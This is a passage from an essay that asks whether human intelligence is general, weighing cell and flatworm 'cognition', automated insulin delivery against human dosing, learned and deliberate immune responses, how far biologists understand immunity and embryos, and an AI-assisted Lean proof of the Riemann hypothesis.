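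A thermostat set to 21 degrees in a cold room also stores a target that differs from current conditions. If that counts as representation, Adams's standard is too low, but he would surely say it doesn't. Nothing in the flatworm experiment resembles thinking of one man in two different ways. Levin can accept the comparison with a thermostat because thermostats are already near the bottom of his scale. The two sides largely agree about what the worm does but disagree about how much a state must do to count as a thought.

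Another philosopher, Carrie Figdor, criticises what she calls the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists identify a trait partly by its evolutionary history and the structures that produce it. If they use "memory" for something in a flatworm's skin and something in a human brain, they may hide that the two evolved separately and work differently. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes a related worry that a permissive definition of cognition would cover any system that organises itself or responds to its surroundings.

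Levin and others who share his view reply that researchers should try the tools of behavioural science on unfamiliar systems and keep them where they lead to discoveries. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that a calculation of K has to include the particular cells, the resources they use and their physical limits, which ties it to real biology. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a description can be useful without being literally true. Physicists can predict the path of a light ray by treating it as the quickest route between two points, but they don't conclude that light is trying to save time.

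Loy and colleagues raised an empirical objection in 2021. They reviewed a century of experiments on associative learning, in which an organism learns to connect one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs connected a bell with food. They found limited evidence of it in single-celled organisms, and some of the results did not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction. They also cite the biologist Lars Chittka, who sees no clear line between simple learning and cognition, partly because the same neural circuits can support both.

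Chittka's point is about where to draw the line, and it doesn't provide the missing evidence that single cells can form associations. The evidence for simpler kinds of learning is better. For example, after repeated exposure to an unpleasant chemical, slime moulds become willing to cross it to reach a reward. Loy's objection also doesn't affect the newt kidney and flatworm examples, because James's definition requires flexibility, and a system can be flexible without learning by association.

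### Did evolution do the searching?

Someone who opens the three-digit lock in ten attempts may have worked out the first two digits by listening to the clicks or found them on a scrap of paper. K is 2 in both cases. An organism's genes can work like the scrap of paper. Over millions of years, animals that responded well to stress survived and passed on their genes. On this view, the cells merely carry out a response that evolution found.

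On Fields and Levin's own suggestion, evolution deserves much of the credit even for how flatworms cope with barium, which looks like a counterexample because they never evolved a response to it. The cells may have inherited a routine for abnormal voltages and used it when barium caused them. The later experiment is compatible with this. Kapsetaki and colleagues kept worms in separate dishes to see whether they would find different solutions, and ten of the 12 worms they analysed had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two shared a different pattern, but two worms are too few to establish a second solution. The worms were clones, so they may have followed the same inherited routine, or they may have searched independently and found the same answer because few others work.

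Tracking one worm's gene activity from first exposure to recovery could help to settle this. If the cells were searching, they might try some patterns and abandon them, whereas an inherited routine should lead more directly to the final pattern. Nobody has been able to do this because measuring a worm's gene activity currently requires killing it.

An evolved ability can still be intelligent, since human reasoning also depends on a brain that evolved. It matters more whether evolution supplied the answer or a way of finding answers. The daily rhythm of cortisol is close to a ready-made answer, while B cells mutate and compete until they produce antibodies that fit a germ none of the person's ancestors met. That makes the immune system perhaps the best candidate in the body for intelligence in James's sense. But this process is natural selection on a small scale, and few biologists would call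 evolution intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin are more open to the comparison, and cite research that finds parallels between evolution and learning.

### Problems without intelligent solvers

Premise 2 of the argument from the body is that immunity, hormone levels and the building of an embryo are problem domains. This premise doesn't depend on whether what cells and organs do is a form of intelligence. A pocket calculator finds square roots, and finding a square root is a problem whether or not the calculator is intelligent. Similarly, when a person's beta cells fail, the person has to use a meter and a syringe to control their blood sugar, which the pancreas did before. It would be odd to say that controlling blood sugar became a problem only then.

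If Adams and Figdor are right, premise 2 still holds, but the argument becomes less persuasive. A mechanism without intelligence can keep blood sugar steady, so a person's inability to do it by thinking may show only that thinking is poorly suited to the task. If Levin is right, success in these domains does take intelligence, which makes them fairer tests of how general a mind is. But a critic of human generality must then explain why the body's intelligence doesn't count as human.

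Levin's framework also supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubt that anyone can count domains without being arbitrary. Fields and Levin hold that observers define problem spaces, and that several observers can usefully describe the same cells in different ways. One physiologist might treat blood sugar control as a single problem, while another treats it as three separate problems, one each for the liver, muscle and fat tissue. On this view, neither would have miscounted.

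## How far can conscious thought govern the body's own processes?

The first half of premise 3 is that conscious thought does not govern immunity, hormone levels or the growth of an embryo. The main objection is that people can fail to control a process for several reasons, most of which have little to do with intelligence.

People may be unable to control a bodily process consciously for several reasons. They may lack sensors, as nobody can feel which antibodies are in their blood. They may lack the means to act, since someone who knew exactly which antibody they needed still couldn't make a B cell produce it. They may be too slow. A person who made one decision per second would need about 57,000 years to make one for each of their 1.8 trillion immune cells. Or they may not understand the process well enough to know what to do, even with good information, working controls and plenty of time.

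Only a lack of comprehension is clearly a limit of intelligence. People who lack the sensors or means to control a bodily process may still understand it, just as a plumber locked out of a boiler room may still know how to fix the boiler. Speed is harder to classify, because people usually regard quick thinking as part of intelligence.

One way to find out what is missing is to give people sensors and a means of acting on the body, then see how well they regulate it. Type 1 diabetes comes close to such an experiment, because patients must control their own blood sugar, which the pancreas normally does. They can lower it with insulin injections or a pump, and many also wear a continuous glucose monitor, which measures glucose under the skin every few minutes. The monitor is close to the tongue facing into the bloodstream that Levin asked his readers to imagine.

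### Diabetes as a test case

Researchers often measure glucose control by "time in range", the percentage of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per litre. Healthy people's glucose is almost always in this range, and the volunteers' average in the glucose-drink experiment never left it.

People who manage their own insulin do much worse. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 randomised trials with 901 young people who had type 1 diabetes. At the start, their blood glucose was in the target range for an average of 51% of the time, or about 12 hours a day. The trials compared standard care with automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm reads a continuous glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Automation added 11.5 percentage points to the time in range,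 or nearly three hours a day.

The algorithm can be very simple. Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, tested the first automated system to win approval, in 2016, and a successor with the same algorithm. Every five minutes the system resets the flow of background insulin, using a rule of roughly this form:

insulin flow = *a* × (glucose − target) + *b* × (sum of past differences from the target) + *c* × (rate at which glucose is changing)

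The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* determine how strongly the pump responds to each quantity. Engineers use the same kind of rule to hold a car at a set speed. The target glucose level is normally 6.7 millimoles per litre, and another term reduces the flow while earlier insulin is still working. The user still has to count carbohydrates and request insulin for meals.

Jendle and colleagues assigned 252 children and adults either to this system or to continued daily injections for six months. Among people who started with poor control, HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous two or three months, fell from 9.1% to 7.7% with the system and from 8.9% to 8.2% with injections. Among those who started with good control, HbA1c hardly changed in either group, but people using the system spent about 70 fewer minutes a day with low blood sugar.

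That trial compared whole packages of equipment, because nobody in the injection group had a pump and some had no continuous sensor. Six of the trials in young people made a fairer comparison. Their control groups also had a continuous sensor and a pump, so the main difference was whether a person or an algorithm adjusted the insulin. The algorithm still did better by 13.5 points.

Automated insulin delivery also controlled blood glucose better than parents did. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial with 102 children aged two to five, who rely on adults to dose their insulin. All the children had continuous glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, the automated group's glucose was in range 69.3% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the standard-care group.

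Sleep may be only part of the explanation. In Steiman de Visser and colleagues' analysis, automation added 19.7 points at night and only 8.5 during the day, but *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of one system and found similar gains by day and by night. People are also busy when awake, and few can think about their blood sugar through every lesson or meeting.

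Sensors matter as well. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with ordinary pumps, basic automated systems increased time in range by about 20 percentage points and more advanced ones by about 24. These gains are larger than the 13.5-point gain over pumps with sensors, as one would expect if a sensor helps people dose themselves. However, the 13.5-point figure comes from a different set of trials, and Stahl-Pehe and colleagues suspect that some trials with disappointing results were never published.

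### What a simple controller shows

The algorithm that Jendle and colleagues tested can't learn chess and has no concept of a meal. Its advantage is that it adjusts the insulin 288 times a day and does nothing else. A person with the same sensor and pump could apply the same rule with a pocket calculator, and would probably do just as well for an hour or two. Over weeks, the person falls behind mainly because of limited speed and attention, rather than limited comprehension.

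People also wrote the algorithms. One of the 11 trials in young people tested OpenAPS, free software that grew out of efforts by people with diabetes to automate their own pumps. Someone who sets a blood sugar target, builds a machine to meet it and checks the results is deliberately controlling their blood sugar, even while they sleep.

Goldfeder and colleagues count limits of time and attention against a mind, so they could reply that a mind that needs a machine to monitor blood sugar has reached such a limit. That is fair, but this limits how many things a person can do at once. Premise 3 is supposed to support a conclusion about the *kinds* of problem people can handle, and a person who can control blood sugar for an hour can handle this kind.

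No automated system comes close to a healthy pancreas, either. Insulin from a pump acts later than insulin from the pancreas because it has to seep into the blood from under the skin. Most pumps contain no glucagon, so they can lower blood sugar but can't raise it. A perfect reasoner with the same equipment would face the same delays. The equipment can also fail in ways a pancreas doesn't. Steiman de Visser and colleagues counted eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid when the body runs short of insulin, and seven were in the automated groups. But those groups were larger, and eight cases are too few to show whether automation raises the risk.

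Some systems need no help with meals, but there is little evidence on them. Only one of Stahl-Pehe and colleagues' 46 trials tested such a system. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes another trial, with 26 adults on dialysis who had type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Their blood sugar was in range 52.8% of the time with full automation and 37.7% with their usual treatment. During the usual treatment, though, they couldn't see their sensor's readings, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have reasoned with the same information as the machine.

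### Immune reactions that nobody chooses

People with diabetes govern their blood sugar in a full sense, because they can choose a target, act, check the result and correct it. Influence is much weaker than this kind of control. Embarrassment makes people blush, but few people can blush on purpose and nobody can choose how red they turn. Experiments since the 1970s have shown that the brain influences the immune system, but most of the effects they found are like blushing in that people can't deliberately control them.

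In *Behaviorally conditioned immunosuppression*, Ader and Cohen (1975) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water together with cyclophosphamide, a drug that makes rats ill and suppresses their immune systems. Three days later they injected the rats with sheep red blood cells, which normally provoke antibodies. Rats that tasted saccharin again around the time of this injection or afterwards made fewer antibodies than trained rats that did not taste it again. Ader and Cohen repeated the training with lithium chloride, which also makes rats ill but does not suppress immunity. These rats learned to avoid saccharin too, but its taste did not reduce their antibodies, so nausea or dislike alone could not explain the first result.

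Many immunologists were sceptical, although Metalnikov and Chorine had reported learned immune reactions in guinea pigs and rabbits as early as 1926, according to *The efferent pathway hypothesis*. In three later experiments in *Conditional Immunomodulation Following Training With Cyclophosphamide*, rats learned to avoid saccharin, but its taste did not suppress their antibodies and, if anything, seemed to counteract the drug. But *Differential gene expression during recall of behaviorally conditioned immune enhancement in rats* reports that many laboratories have replicated learned immune suppression.

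It happens in people too. Albring, Wendt and colleagues (2012), in *Placebo Effects on the Immune Response in Humans*, gave 17 men a green strawberry milk flavoured with lavender, along with capsules of cyclosporin A, a drug that suppresses immunity, four times over three days. Five days later the men drank the milk four more times with dummy capsules. Their blood cells then released less interleukin-2, a signal that helps T cells multiply, than those of 15 men who had received only dummy capsules throughout. Another group, who drank the milk only once after the drug doses, showed no measurable effect.

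Albring and colleagues also tested whether belief alone would work. They told 33 other men that they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving the drug, then gave them all dummy capsules. Interleukin-2 did not fall significantly in any group, even among those told they had a 100% chance. Belief apparently did not change the men's immune cells, although a familiar taste had done so in the other participants. But each group had only eight or nine men, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

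A person could deliberately use this kind of learning by drinking the milk, much as anyone can trigger insulin release by eating. But the response first has to be trained with a drug, and changing one signal doesn't guarantee the result the patient wants. *Sustained learned immunosuppression could not prevent local allergic ear swelling* describes rats that received a conditioned taste with a quarter of the usual drug dose. Their interleukin-2 stayed low, but their ears still swelled when they were exposed to the substance they were allergic to.

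Sights can also set off an immune reaction. Trabanelli, Akselrod and colleagues (2025), in *Neural anticipation of virtual infection triggers an immune response*, showed people virtual-reality faces that approached them. Some people saw faces with signs of infectious disease, while others saw neutral or frightened faces. Another group saw no faces and received a flu vaccine. Each group had 15 people, and the researchers took blood samples two hours apart. The infectious faces changed the numbers and activity of innate lymphoid cells, which respond early in an infection and lack the receptors that T and B cells use to recognize specific pathogens. The changes resembled those after the vaccine, and a second experiment with 32 new participants confirmed the difference between infectious and neutral faces. Natural killer cells, which also act early, did not change after either the faces or the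 vaccine.

The study was exploratory, and disgust is hard to separate from a sense of infection. In an addendum published in 2026, the team acknowledged earlier research on sights of disease, including some studies in which harmless images changed immune markers in saliva about as much as images of sick people did. If the effect is real, the brain triggered an immune response without conscious instruction. The participants' immune cells changed even though they knew they were wearing a headset and could not catch anything from a computer graphic.

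### Changing an immune response on purpose

Breathing gives people a better way to influence the body's processes, because it runs automatically but can also be controlled deliberately. Kox and colleagues (2014), in *Voluntary activation of the sympathetic nervous system*, randomly assigned 24 healthy men to ten days of training or to none. The training combined meditation, immersion in ice-cold water, and fast breathing followed by breath-holding. The researchers then injected all the men with endotoxin, a component of *E. coli* bacteria that causes fever and flu-like symptoms for a few hours. The trained men practised their breathing from half an hour before the injection until two and a half hours after it, according to *The role of outcome expectancies for a training program*.

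The trained men had less fever and milder symptoms. *Does the Wim Hof Method have a beneficial impact* reports that three signals that promote inflammation were 51% to 57% lower than in the untrained men, and that interleukin-10, which restrains inflammation, was 194% higher. The fast breathing and breath-holding made the men's blood less acidic and lowered its oxygen for short periods, and their adrenaline rose. Men with higher adrenaline tended to have higher interleukin-10 afterwards, with a correlation of 0.82. *Involvement of Lactate and Pyruvate in the Anti-Inflammatory Effects*, a later analysis of blood from the same trial, suggests that two products of sugar metabolism also contributed.

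A follow-up trial by Zwaag and colleagues tested the parts of the training separately. Cold exposure alone did not change the immune signals. Breathing exercises alone lowered two of the inflammatory signals, and the combination had a stronger effect. A different technique, slow breathing, may also work. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of breathing-based well-being practices* describes a trial in which patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who breathed six times a minute had lower levels of one inflammatory signal afterwards than patients who did not.

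The trained men had some control over their immune systems, because they could start and stop the exercises when they chose and the effect went in a predictable direction. But they could not feel their interleukin-10, so they had no way to aim for a particular level or notice an overshoot. No one has found a breathing pattern that selects a particular antibody, either. The exercises turn down several signals at once, which is welcome after an injection of harmless fragments but might not be during an infection that inflammation helps to clear.

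*Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the effect of thought itself. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in January 2026. The team randomly divided 85 healthy adults into three groups. In one, 34 people lay in a brain scanner and tried mental strategies, such as remembering a trip. After each attempt they saw a score for how much they had raised activity in two reward regions, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the nucleus accumbens. Another 34 received scores for brain networks unrelated to reward, and 17 had no training. All 85 then received a hepatitis B vaccine.

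Among the 60 trained people in the main analysis, those whose VTA activity rose more during training tended to gain more antibodies. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in VTA activity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in antibody gains. Activity in the nucleus accumbens showed no such relationship. High VTA activity was associated with strategies that involved looking forward to something good. But antibody levels did not differ significantly between the three groups.

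Smithsonian Magazine's *Positive Thinking Might Boost Your Immune System's Responses to Vaccines* reports that Talma Hendler, one of the senior researchers, told the Guardian the link was seemingly causal. A commentary in the same journal as the trial, *Placebo effect influences vaccine responses* (2026), calls the trial direct evidence that the placebo effect can shape antibody responses. Both claims go further than the data support, because they rest on a correlation among individuals, who may differ in other ways that affect both their brains and their antibodies. Random assignment guards against such differences only in comparisons between groups. The researchers ruled out some of these differences, such as general motivation and success at the task, but could not rule out all of them.

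The lack of a group difference doesn't refute the idea either. VTA activity rose in both trained groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly, so the trial didn't really compare people who had raised it with people who had not. Scientific American's *Brain training may boost immune response to vaccines* suggests that training the nucleus accumbens at the same time may also have obscured the result.

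The scanner gave people feedback on brain activity they cannot normally perceive, but the study does not show that only the lack of such a sensor had held them back. VTA activity also rose in people whose scores came from other parts of the brain, so they did not need feedback from the VTA to raise it. The participants were also not trying to make antibodies. The researchers did not tell them the hypothesis or show them their antibody levels during training. At most, they learned to control a brain region that may have a modest influence on immunity.

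Everyone in the trial also received a vaccine, which is a much more powerful way to govern the immune system. Doctors choose the germ, the dose and the date, and a blood test can show them whether to give another injection. After the vaccine, 60 of the 67 trained people whose blood the team tested had antibodies above the threshold for a response. No one has to sense or command a B cell to do any of this, so Premise 3 is true of immunity only if it refers to thought without tools.

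Tools give people much less control over how an embryo develops. A woman can take folic acid to lower the risk of certain birth defects, and doctors can treat some conditions before birth, but no one can direct where the limbs and organs form. Better sensors and finer instruments would not be enough, because someone would also have to know which signals to alter, in which cells and when, and people may well lack that understanding.

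## How well does science understand immune systems and embryos?

Biologists have learned nearly everything they know about immunity and embryos from microscopes, mutant mice and laboratory tests, such as those that measure antibodies in blood, rather than from what people can feel in their own bodies. So the second half of premise 3, that conscious thought understands these processes only in part, depends on how much of them science can explain.

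"Understand" can mean more or less. Four grades are useful here:

1. **Individual explanation.** One person can explain how the thing works, as a mechanic can explain a bicycle.
2. **Shared explanation.** A community can explain it, but each member knows only some of it. No engineer can explain every part of an airliner.
3. **Prediction.** People can say what will happen, but only with the help of an instrument or model, as with next week's rain.
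4. **Checking.** People can only tell whether an answer is right. Anyone can see that a key opens a lock without knowing how locks work.

Our understanding of a single process can get different grades for different questions. Immunologists can explain why antibodies improve during an infection, but they can't predict which antibodies a particular patient will make. This is partly because immune cells assemble their receptors at random, and people can understand a random process without being able to predict its outcome.

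### Treatments that came before explanations

People could check that vaccination worked more than a century before they could explain why. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease, and later exposed him to smallpox. The boy stayed healthy. Jenner could see that the method worked, but he knew nothing of viruses, antibodies or B cells. An immunologist today can explain it in a few minutes: the two viruses are so similar that memory cells formed against one also respond to the other.

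Developing engineered immune cells required much more understanding from the start. In CAR T therapy, doctors take T cells from a patient, add a gene for an artificial receptor and put the cells back. The outer part of the receptor binds to a chosen molecule on cancer cells, and the inner part activates the T cell. One person can explain what each part does, but doctors still can't predict from that which tumours the cells will destroy. The therapy has transformed the treatment of blood cancers but has worked less well against other cancers, partly because some tumours display too little of the target molecule, according to Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, which introduces an AI model of how cells respond to treatment.

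In 2006 the embryologists Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that could make skin cells from mice resemble the cells of an early embryo. They started with 24 genes that they thought might keep embryonic cells in their flexible state. When they added all 24 to the skin cells, a few of the cells changed, and they then left out genes one at a time until they had found four that were enough. A student can memorise the four genes, but very few of the treated cells converted, and at first nobody could explain why those cells did and their neighbours did not. Knowing the four genes also doesn't explain how an embryo makes a hand.

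In each of these cases, people make a small change and living cells carry out most of the process. Jenner didn't have to find an antibody against smallpox, because the B cells of the boy he vaccinated made one. Medical success is therefore a poor measure of how much people understand.

### Could a biologist fix a radio?

Another way to judge the science is to try its methods on something people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happened. One laboratory would announce that the aerial was the most important component. Another would find a second aerial inside the case and show that the radio could play without the first. The two would argue until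 somebody discovered the switch that selects between them.

The biologists might succeed if a part had burnt out, because it would look different from the same part in a working radio. They would probably fail if several parts were badly tuned, because those parts would look normal and have all the right connections. Immunology has found faults that resemble a burnt-out part, such as the *Foxp3* mutation in scurfy mice, but most people with an autoimmune disease have no single fault like that.

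Lazebnik accepts that a human brain can keep track of only a limited number of variables, but he blames biologists' language. Engineers use circuit diagrams with standard symbols and quantities, which let many ordinary engineers combine their work on a system that would otherwise need a genius. Biologists draw arrows between proteins and write that a "balance" between them "appears to control" something. If Lazebnik is right, biology lacks a notation that people could invent. His own radio stayed broken, though, partly because he no longer had its circuit diagram, and the essay is a satire that doesn't test his claim.

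Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation let Jonas and Kording record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain. They applied the methods while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

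The researchers first disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but no transistor is specific to a game. They carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, which one game happened to need at that moment and another did not. A careless researcher might have concluded from these results that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

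Other methods misled in similar ways. A few transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although none of them directly controlled brightness. Regions of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The most successful analysis looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, and identified the chip's clock and the signal that shows whether the chip is reading or writing memory.

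No method revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Electrical engineering students learn this as undergraduates, so the chip is well within human understanding. The failure lay in the methods, or in how Jonas and Kording had to use them. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. They also warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, which differ in many ways.

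The simulation matters as much as the failed analyses. It predicts everything the chip will do, but anyone could run it without knowing what a register is, so being able to predict a system perfectly doesn't mean we can explain it.

### Models of proteins and cells

Protein structure is the clearest success for prediction in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. Nobody can follow its calculation the way they would follow an argument, but biologists can use the predicted shapes to explain other things.

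Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, used predicted protein shapes to study a bacterium with one of the smallest working genomes ever made. For one protein of unknown function, comparing sequences found no convincing relatives. Comparing its predicted shape with known ones found many close matches in a family that often binds to fats in cell membranes, which suggested a plausible function. AlphaFold also made mistakes. In some membrane proteins it merged two neighbouring coils into one, perhaps because it doesn't account for the membrane.

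AI models can now also help design antibodies. Aureka (2026), a biotechnology company, describes a blind contest in which 29 organisations submitted designs or predictions and independent laboratories tested 511 antibodies. In one task, entrants received data from early work to improve an antibody against the coronavirus and had to design better ones. Aureka's best entry bound its target about 2,000 times as tightly as the original antibody. That target is one of the most studied proteins, so the result may not carry over to a new germ.

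A whole cell is much harder to model than a protein. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated a close relative of Mushegian's bacterium, with fewer than 500 genes, as it copied its DNA, grew and divided. The model reproduced several measurements of the real cell, including the number of ribosomes, which build proteins. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that simulating each 105-minute life cycle took six days of computer time and that, on average, the simulated cycle came within two minutes of the real one. The team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments, so the match is not a pure prediction. Biologists can simulate such a cell dividing, but they still don't know the function of about 15% of the genes in Mushegian's version.

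A human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody has simulated a cell in enough detail to include them all. Researchers instead train AI models on data from experiments in which they raise or lower the activity of particular genes and measure how all the others respond. To find out whether a model has learned anything useful, they compare its predictions with a baseline, a prediction so simple that it uses almost no biology.

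Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models on cancer cells in which researchers had boosted two genes, A and B, at once. The baseline adds the effects of boosting each gene alone:

activity with A and B boosted = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − normal activity

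If another gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, and it rises to 6 when gene A is altered and to 7 when gene B is altered, the baseline adds the two increases and predicts 8 when both are altered. All seven models made larger errors than this baseline. A good model ought to be most useful when two genes together have an effect that the sum does not predict, but none of the seven was better at finding those cases than the assumption that nothing changes. In a further test on genes the models had not seen altered, none of the deep-learning models consistently predicted better than the average response to altering other genes.

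A public contest had a similar result. More than 1,200 teams tried to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when one of their genes becomes less active. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports progress in identifying which genes respond, but the models did not consistently beat simple baselines, and almost all did worse than the baseline at predicting activity across the whole set of genes. The winning team added ordinary statistics to its AI model because AI alone had not reliably outperformed statistical methods.

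Models that predict how cells respond to a change can look much better than they are, because most genes hardly respond to any one change. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, compared 13 methods on 25 datasets, some from immune cells. For single genes, predicted and measured activity usually had a correlation above 0.95, but a model can score that well by describing the cell as it was before the experiment. PerturbNet was clearly better than the other methods at finding which genes had changed in activity. No method worked reliably on cell types whose responses were not in its training data.

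Newer models have done better. Google DeepMind reports that CellGemma beat the average response in all 32 of its tests and captured nearly 50% more of the real signal. For pairs of genes, though, adding the two genes' separate effects is a harder baseline to beat than the average. CellGemma also helped researchers choose drugs to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a target for CAR T cells. In the laboratory, CAR T cells killed tumour cells treated with these drugs but could not clear untreated ones.

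The 2026 contest was harder, because Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) asked for predictions in six cell lines without showing entrants how any of them responded to a change. Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, won against about 1,500 competitors. These results make it risky to treat the failures of 2025 as a lasting barrier, although winning doesn't show how much better a model is than a simple average.

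### Why bodies are hard to improve or copy

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) explains why improving human bodies is hard even for capable engineers, although one might expect people who understood bodies well to be good at it. Anyone who proposes an improvement has to explain why humans haven't already evolved that way. Evolution has had a very long time to find the easy improvements, and a change that looks helpful may have a hidden drawback.

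They describe three kinds of good answer. First, conditions may have changed since humans evolved. Fighting infection uses a lot of energy (human metabolism rises by about 13% for each degree of fever), so an immune system that saved energy when food was scarce may save too much for people who have plenty to eat. Second, people may want something evolution did not favour, such as contraception. Third, people may have tools that evolution lacked. Vaccines seem to be an example, because no mutation could supply a body with a harmless sample of a germ it had yet to meet. None of these answers requires people to be better designers than evolution, or to understand the whole system they are changing.

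Designing a living thing from scratch would require far more. Some people argue that humans could never design anything as compact as a bacterium, which fits the machinery for feeding, repairing and copying itself into a space about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The nearest thing to a test is the minimal bacterium. Its makers built its DNA chemically, but they took its genes from an existing bacterium and removed those it could live without, reducing the number from 901 to 473. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues reported in 2016 that their first design, which relied largely on what biologists already knew, did not produce a living cell. They needed more experiments to learn which genes to keep. Even then, the successful version took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

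So the argument is right about the present, but it doesn't show that today's limits are permanent, because evolution took billions of years and countless failed bacteria, while the first synthetic bacterial genomes are less than twenty years old.

### A proof that people could check but not follow

Mathematics, like biology, has answers that people can't explain. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests each step against the basic rules of logic, and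 that several independently written versions of the kernel guard against errors in any one of them.

The checks showed that the proof was correct, but the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself did not yet understand all the arguments.

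Even checking the proof required some understanding. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to make sure it is the right statement. Mathematicians understood the question well and could do this. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Lean community compared Alpöge's version with the definition already in its library and found that they matched.

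The length of the proof is weak evidence of whether people can grasp it. Anthropic also used Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s in a form other specialists could follow. The Lean version ran to 13 million lines because, Anthropic explains, Lean needs every trivial step and much of the earlier mathematics.

The first version of the Riemann proof would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page, too many for anyone to check by hand. A much shorter version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version has 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 pages, and that it passed his computer checks. A specialist could read all of it but might still not see why the proof works. Rubinstein had already begun drafting an explanation for other mathematicians.

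People can also struggle with proofs they find themselves. In Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Peter Scholze described finishing a proof so intricate that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head and was not certain it was right. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* says that nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Users of the proof assistant Lean checked it over the following months and found it correct.

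### A limit of the mind, or unfinished work?

We would expect slow progress whether or not human intelligence is general, so the direction of progress is more informative than its speed. The Riemann proof is too new to judge. With vaccination, people could at first only check that it worked, but an individual can now understand why, and understanding of insulin progressed similarly. Both show that people can come to explain a success they didn't understand at first. But both are cases that went well, and nobody can yet identify the cases that will never be explained.

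The best evidence for a limit is that a person can keep only a few variables in mind, while a cell has thousands that affect one another. But a modern computer chip, with billions of transistors, also has too many parts to keep in mind. Engineers cope by dividing it into modules that different people can understand separately. Evolution did not select bodies for being easy to divide this way. Jonas and Kording worry that if the brain isn't simple, guessing at models and testing them may never lead to the right one.

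Some of the body's processes can be explained separately. A physiologist can explain how insulin and glucagon steady blood sugar without mentioning antibodies, and an embryologist can explain the Bicoid gradient without mentioning blood sugar or antibodies. Understanding is weakest where many genes act together, which is also where the cell models have had the most trouble. Some of these interactions may have no short explanation. If so, a mind with a far larger memory might predict them better than people can, but it wouldn't find a simple explanation either.

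People understand immunity and embryos only in part, so Premise 3 is currently true. How much this counts against human intelligence depends on whether one person must understand the whole system or a group can share the understanding. By the first standard, humans do not understand immune systems, but they also do not understand airliners, which they can build.

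## Do problems we cannot imagine show that human intelligence is specialised?

People can at least name and study problems such as immune systems and embryos. Yann LeCun thinks they cannot do this with most problems, and that human intelligence seems general to people only because they cannot conceive of the problems they are blind to.

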